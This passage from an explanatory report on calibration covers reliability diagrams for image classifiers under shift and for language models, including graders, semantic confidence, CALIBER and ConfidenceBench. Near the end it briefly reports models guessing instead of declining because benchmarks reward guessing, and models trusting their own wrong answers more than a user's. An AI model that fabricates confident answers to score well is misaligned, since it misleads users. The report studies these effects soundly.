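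Calibrators fitted with texture images had the best ECEs and Brier scores under shift on all eight datasets, with every training loss tested. Plain temperature scaling with these images was the most consistent, and at least as good as energy-based calibration. When all the calibrators used the images, the researchers found no significant differences between methods, so the benefit of the energy-based method seems to come from its extra images rather than the energy. Whether the textures resembled the task's own images made little difference. They helped on mammograms as well as on color photographs.

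For networks trained from scratch, the significance test compared the methods within each of 48 combinations of dataset and architecture. These combinations are not independent, because they come from only eight datasets and networks tested on the same images tend to succeed and fail together. The consistency across all eight datasets is therefore stronger evidence than the test.

On the same tasks, Tomani and colleagues' method, which lowers confidence for inputs far from the training examples, substantially improved calibration under shift for mammograms but made little difference for Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. On CameLyon, it made calibration under shift worse when combined with two of the calibrators. Designing a method for shift did not by itself give it an advantage over a simpler one.

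### The cost on familiar data

Roschewitz and colleagues also found the trade-off from the two-class example in their real results. On five of the eight datasets, methods with lower ECE under shift tended to have higher ECE on familiar images. The pattern was clearest for calibrators fitted with texture images. A hospital that mostly receives scans from its old scanner could therefore end up with worse calibration overall if it adopts the method that ranks first on scans from a new one.

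Training a network to be less confident had a similar effect. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class, from 1 to 0.975 for a two-class task in the study. Entropy regularization rewards spreading probability more evenly across classes. Among networks that were not recalibrated after training, those trained with both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Either technique alone was less consistent.

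After recalibration, these gains largely disappeared, and no training loss consistently beat the standard one. Someone who plans to recalibrate a network therefore has little reason to change its training loss.

*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) proposes a way to avoid the trade-off, noting that calibrators designed for particular shifts may perform worse on familiar data. Its calibrator is fitted only on familiar validation images, but it also uses the network's predictions for altered copies of each image, such as rotated or gray ones. If the predictions change, the original answer is more likely to be wrong, and the calibrator can lower its confidence. The paper reports competitive calibration on both familiar and shifted test sets. The approach can only work when a mistake makes the predictions inconsistent, so a network that calls a blurred cat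 a dog in every copy would keep its high confidence.

Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, reduced the errors without this trade-off. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, classifiers built on foundation models had substantially better Brier scores and ECEs under shift than networks trained from scratch. Recalibrating with texture images improved them further. For these classifiers, temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration, averaged over familiar and shifted data, on six of the eight datasets.

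The improvement came from pretraining, not from network size. Among networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* instead found that in most model families, larger models stayed better calibrated under distortion. Most of its models were pretrained on large image collections, which may explain the difference, since a large network trained on a small dataset can more easily become overconfident. The same study found that increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on calibration for in-distribution photographs. That comparison is narrower than one between training from scratch and starting from a foundation model, and it does not measure the effect under shift.

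### Are ensembles better calibrated than their members?

Roschewitz and colleagues describe the literature on ensembles and calibration as contradictory. They cite Kumar and colleagues (2022), who found that combining different calibrated models improved calibration, and Seligmann and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles were more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method. However, Rahaman and Thiery (2021) reported that ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members, and Wu and Gales (2021) explained why calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated ensemble.

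Much of the disagreement can be traced to how averaging works. For an ensemble of *N* networks, let *p<sub>k</sub><sup>(i)</sup>* be the probability that network *i* gives to class *k*. Then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_k^{(i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k p_k^{(i)}$$

An ensemble's confidence is at most the average confidence of its members, and the two are equal only if all the networks share a top class. Averaging the networks' predictions also usually raises accuracy. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both reduce overconfidence, but they also increase any underconfidence.

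An ensemble can be worse calibrated than its members on familiar images but much better calibrated on shifted ones. Suppose the members are calibrated on familiar images, with an average confidence and accuracy of 0.90. The ensemble might have a confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.92, which makes it underconfident by 0.06. On shifted images, the members might have a confidence of 0.85 but an accuracy of only 0.65, which makes them overconfident by 0.20. If the ensemble has a confidence of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.70 on those images, it is overconfident by only 0.04.

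Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles of three models drawn at random from those they had already trained. Under shift, the ensembles had lower ECEs than individual models, regardless of the recalibration method. The advantage was even clearer in the Brier score, which also reflects the ensembles' higher accuracy. The benefit is not limited to one way of building an ensemble, since these ensembles could mix architectures, whereas Ovadia and colleagues used ten models with the same architecture.

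Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images than fitting one temperature to the finished ensemble. On familiar images, the reverse was true for five datasets. Fitting the temperature after averaging undoes some of the reduction in confidence that made the ensemble useful under shift. In the example above, it would raise the ensemble's familiar confidence from 0.86 to 0.92. If every answer in a two-class task had the ensemble's mean confidence, the same temperature would raise the shifted confidence from 0.74 to about 0.80, increasing overconfidence from 0.04 to 0.10.

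The texture images that helped single networks often made ensembles worse. They worsened ensemble calibration under shift on the RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon datasets, and worsened it even more on in-distribution images. This is probably because textures and averaging both lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. Their best overall results came from ensembles whose members came from foundation models.

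### Better than the alternatives, but not always uncertain enough

An ensemble can rank first in a comparison and still be overconfident far from its training data. Grefsrud and colleagues used synthetic data to test four neural methods: two kinds of ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output a measure of its own uncertainty. None became reliably more uncertain on points far from the training data. Such points resemble shifted inputs more than inputs from unknown classes.

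Ensembles lead on distorted photographs but can still be confident on points far outside the training data. Blur changes an image gradually, and the networks' predictions may begin to differ. A distant point can lie deep inside the region that every network assigns to the same class, so their predictions agree and the average stays confident.

### What the choice of measure changes

Ensembles had the best median Brier scores on distorted CIFAR-10, distorted ImageNet and the randomized advertising data. The place of dropout is much less certain. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling on photographs, but on ImageNet their own figures support this only for ECE:

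| Method on distorted ImageNet | Median ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Dropout had the second-best ECE, after the ensemble, but the worst Brier score, and its negative log-likelihood was also worse than the plain network's. Its confidences matched its accuracy fairly well on average, but its probabilities as a whole were less informative. Dropout might still suit someone who needs a trustworthy error rate, but not someone who needs the best possible probability for each photograph.

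No study in this report compares SWAG with an ensemble of separately trained networks on shifted inputs. Maddox and colleagues left such ensembles out of their STL-10 comparison, Ovadia and colleagues did not test SWAG, and Roschewitz and colleagues deliberately excluded Bayesian networks. Combining the published ECEs would not substitute for a direct comparison, because the datasets, architectures and shifts differ.

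Even a reliable difference in ECE may matter less than a difference in accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compares two models in a setting where people review the least confident answers at a fixed cost. One model's classification error was 0.08 lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. This more accurate model had the lower total cost at every tested ratio of error cost to review cost, as long as people reviewed no more than about 70% of the cases.

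## How are reliability diagrams used for language models on unfamiliar questions?

The classifiers compared so far choose from a fixed list, so their confidence and the correct answer are easy to define. A language model generates free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its reliability diagram has the same axes and diagonal, but researchers must first decide how to define the model's confidence and which answers to count as correct, and both decisions can change the curve.

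### Measuring confidence in a written answer

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y<sub>t</sub>* is token *t* of the answer and *T* is the number of tokens. Long answers get low probabilities even when every token is likely. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give the whole answer a probability of about 0.35, so researchers often take the *T*-th root of this probability, which gives 0.9 again. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model gives each wording only part of the probability.

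Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a pair of diagrams for part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. GPT-4's points were close to the diagonal before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and much further from it afterwards. The bins contain the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so overconfidence puts points below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones, as in a per-class diagram.

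Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even when a company doesn't release token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the request. It can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answer when it was presented as the model's own and as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's own.

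Another approach is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning. If 40 of 50 answers name Paris, in whatever words, the confidence is 0.8. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call this semantic confidence. This measure fails when a question has several right answers, because a model that alternates between them appears unsure. According to *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), models became more accurate but less confident as the number of correct answers rose. Confidence fell more in bigger models, which alternated among more of the correct answers.

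A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another, so a diagram is hard to interpret unless the paper names the measure it used.

### How the grader moves the curve

Free text also makes it harder to decide which answers are right. Many studies use a second language model as a grader to compare each answer with a reference. Suppose the grader accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. A bin with true accuracy *a* then has a measured accuracy of

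$$\text{acc}_{\text{measured}} = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

If a grader marks 95% of correct answers (*s* = 0.95) and 10% of wrong answers (*f* = 0.10) as correct, a true accuracy of 0.90 is measured as 0.865, and 0.20 as 0.27. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident on the right of the diagram and underconfident on the left. A larger test set does not remove this bias. The distortion can be severe on hard questions. If only 5% of answers are right, the measured accuracy is about 14%.

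If a grader marks a fraction *s* of correct answers and a fraction *f* of incorrect answers as correct, the model's true accuracy is *a* = (measured accuracy − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a corrected estimate of accuracy with confidence intervals. But the grader's error rates may differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse their order while the result still looks statistically secure.

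Grading errors are more harmful when they are related to confidence. Suppose a grader that counts matching words tends to reject long answers, including correct ones. Long answers also have low sequence probabilities, so the grader marks too many low-confidence answers wrong, and confidence seems to identify errors better than it does. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that answer length biases existing benchmarks in this way. Language-model graders were more robust than word matching, though the paper recommends checking them against human judgments before using them on a new task.

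### What counts as an unfamiliar question?

Researchers usually can't tell whether a language model's training text included a test question or something very similar, because that text is vast and often undisclosed. The CIFAR-10 training set, by contrast, is public, so anyone can check whether it contains a given photograph. Papers on language models often call a question set "out-of-distribution" if the confidence estimate wasn't trained on it, even though the model's training text may cover the same subjects extensively. These questions normally have correct answers, so they are shifted inputs.

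Nakkiran and colleagues treat their question sets as in-distribution. Their theory strictly applies only to a model trained on the same distribution as the test questions, but they argue that pretraining data are broad enough for models to behave as if they met this condition. They expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without the training data, nobody can check the assumption directly, and inferring it from good calibration would be circular.

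Questions about future events are a safer choice because their outcomes cannot be in the training data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) presents reliability diagrams for forecasts by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. Like the original weather diagrams, these plot forecasts of events. The size of each point shows how many forecasts it represents, so readers can see which points are based on very few.

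### Agreement in meaning

To measure semantic confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Show the model five example questions with answers, then sample 50 answers to the test question.
2. Reduce each answer to a short standard form, such as "Paris".
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Take the share of the largest group as the confidence, and count the model as right if that group matches the reference answer.

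Simple text rules group most of the mathematical answers, and a second language model groups the rest. Grouping mistakes change the confidence, which moves points horizontally on the diagram. If 25 of 50 answers are "Seattle", 15 are "Seattle, WA" and 10 are "Portland", the confidence is 0.8 if the first two are grouped and 0.5 if they are not. The confidence is also noisy. If the model's true probability for an answer is 0.7, that answer's share of 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.065.

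The study covers more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer. It uses two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The SimpleQA questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. The diagrams are kernel-smoothed with a fixed bandwidth of 0.05, and the individual diagrams include separate histograms for right and wrong answers.

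Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, had curves close to the diagonal when they answered in a few words or one sentence. This held on all four question sets, including SimpleQA, and for models with fewer than a billion parameters as well as much larger ones. So hard questions alone did not make these models overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with a partly proved, partly conjectural theory about how pretraining reduces loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its training loss by giving less probability to every wording of its most probable answer on those questions. Training should make this easy adjustment if the network can estimate from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

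Post-training often moved models off the diagonal, usually toward overconfidence. In one family based on Mistral-7B, a version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated. The type of loss may explain this difference, because imitation uses the same type as pretraining and preference training does not.

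Asking for step-by-step reasoning also hurt calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. If 60% of the attempts agree and the common answer is right 98% of the time, the point lies 0.38 above the diagonal. The models cannot easily predict their final answer before working through the problem, so the explanation does not predict that they will be calibrated here.

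### Training a model to state its confidence

Most people use post-trained models and see only the text, so a calibrated stated confidence would be more useful to them than one that takes 50 samples. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train models to state two confidences, one before reasoning and one after answering. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem 32 times and receives a reward for each attempt. Besides rewards for correctness and format, the method gives

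$$R_{\text{before}} = 1-(p_{\text{before}}-\hat{a})^2 \qquad R_{\text{after}} = 1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2$$

Here *â* is the share of the 32 attempts that were right, and *c* is 1 if this attempt was right and 0 if not. The confidence before reasoning should therefore match the model's chance of solving the problem, and the confidence after reasoning should reflect the answer the model gave.

The training data were BigMathDigits, a set of 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 more problems of this kind and on three datasets they call out-of-distribution: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Moving from mathematics to trivia changes both the subject and the form of the answer.

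The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows the ECE, then the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. Methods marked "lite" are simplified versions of earlier ones. The results for CALIBER use the confidence stated after the answer.

| Method | BigMathDigits | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.942 / 0.506 |
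| CoCA-lite | 0.023 / 0.508 | 0.190 / 0.571 | 0.183 / 0.495 | 0.756 / 0.487 |
| COREA-lite | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.090 / 0.733 | 0.183 / 0.868 | 0.492 / 0.683 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.027 / 0.811 | 0.100 / 0.697 | 0.119 / 0.839 | 0.374 / 0.599 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA, and its AUROC was close to the best on both. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it had the lowest ECE on all four sets. The results on the unfamiliar sets are the stronger evidence, because the researchers used the 1,000 mathematics problems both to choose which version of each model to report and to measure its performance. But GPQA has only 198 questions, and although the researchers asked each one 12 times, repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

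No method was well calibrated on SimpleQA, where the models were right about 5% of the time. CALIBER's average confidence there was about 0.45. Stating 0.05 for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with CALIBER's 0.214.

Finlay and colleagues suggest that the confidence stated before reasoning helps because it varies with the subject and difficulty of a question. Their figures support this better for the small model than for the large one. The small model's average confidence before reasoning fell from about 0.75 on mathematics to 0.38 on SimpleQA. The large model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.88, although its accuracy fell from 82% to 5%.

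### When one number covers every answer

CoCA-lite, which states its confidence before reasoning, has almost the same ECE as CALIBER on mathematics, 0.023 compared with 0.022. But its AUROC of 0.508 means that its confidences hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues describe it as close to a constant predictor, and the published scores show how close. The table compares them with those of a model that has the same accuracy but states 0.805 every time:

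| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, CoCA-lite | ECE, always 0.805 | Brier, CoCA-lite | Brier, always 0.805 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| GPQA | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The constant reproduces every score to within 0.001. CoCA-lite looked calibrated on mathematics because its usual confidence happened to be near its accuracy there, and its confidence stayed roughly the same when its accuracy fell to 5%. This is the constant-confidence trick from the ImageNet experiment, but here it arose in training.

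A reliability diagram shows very little about a method whose confidences all fall into one or two bins, because these are too few to form a curve. Finlay and colleagues left CoCA-lite out of their GPQA and SimpleQA diagrams for this reason, so a reader who sees only those diagrams misses the clearest failure in the comparison. A single labeled point for SimpleQA, at confidence 0.805 and accuracy 0.049, would have shown it.

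Stated confidences can also cluster only partly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's probabilities were either near 25 or between 80 and 100. The curve in its smoothed diagram is almost flat, but the middle of the curve is based on very few answers.

### Frontier models and questions without an answer

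Developers of the most capable models rarely publish reliability diagrams. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documents for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They note that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere.

*ConfidenceBench* tests models on 200 new, private multiple-choice questions that they are unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 it would get by guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%. The ECEs of the best models, mostly between 0.07 and 0.09, are too close to rank, because noise alone would give a calibrated model an ECE of at least 0.05 with 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins.

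A model that is calibrated on single questions may also not stay calibrated through a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reliability diagrams for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the first and fifth turns. On factual questions, both were near the diagonal. On technical questions, confidence at the fifth turn was about 0.95, while accuracy was about 0.80.

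A quarter of the questions in *ConfidenceBench* are "unknowable", such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Each has four options, one of which is correct, so a model that is guessing should state 25% confidence. The stronger models often did, but they were underconfident because they were right more than 25% of the time, perhaps because the options contained clues.

A question with a false premise, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win the Fields Medal?", is like an unknown-class input in that every specific answer is wrong. The best response is to point out the problem or decline to answer, so a reliability diagram needs a rule for refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a randomly chosen option with 25% confidence, which is calibrated on average by construction, but only if one of the options is correct.

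Studies of unanswerable questions therefore tend to measure how often models decline to answer, which isn't enough to draw a reliability diagram. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from one such benchmark, AbstentionBench, showing that training models to reason can make them worse at declining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a possible cause: most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A Brier score on stated confidence would penalize wrong guesses more when the model was more confident. A made-up year for Curie's medal would add 0.0025 to the total if the model stated a confidence of 0.05, and 0.81 if it stated 0.9.
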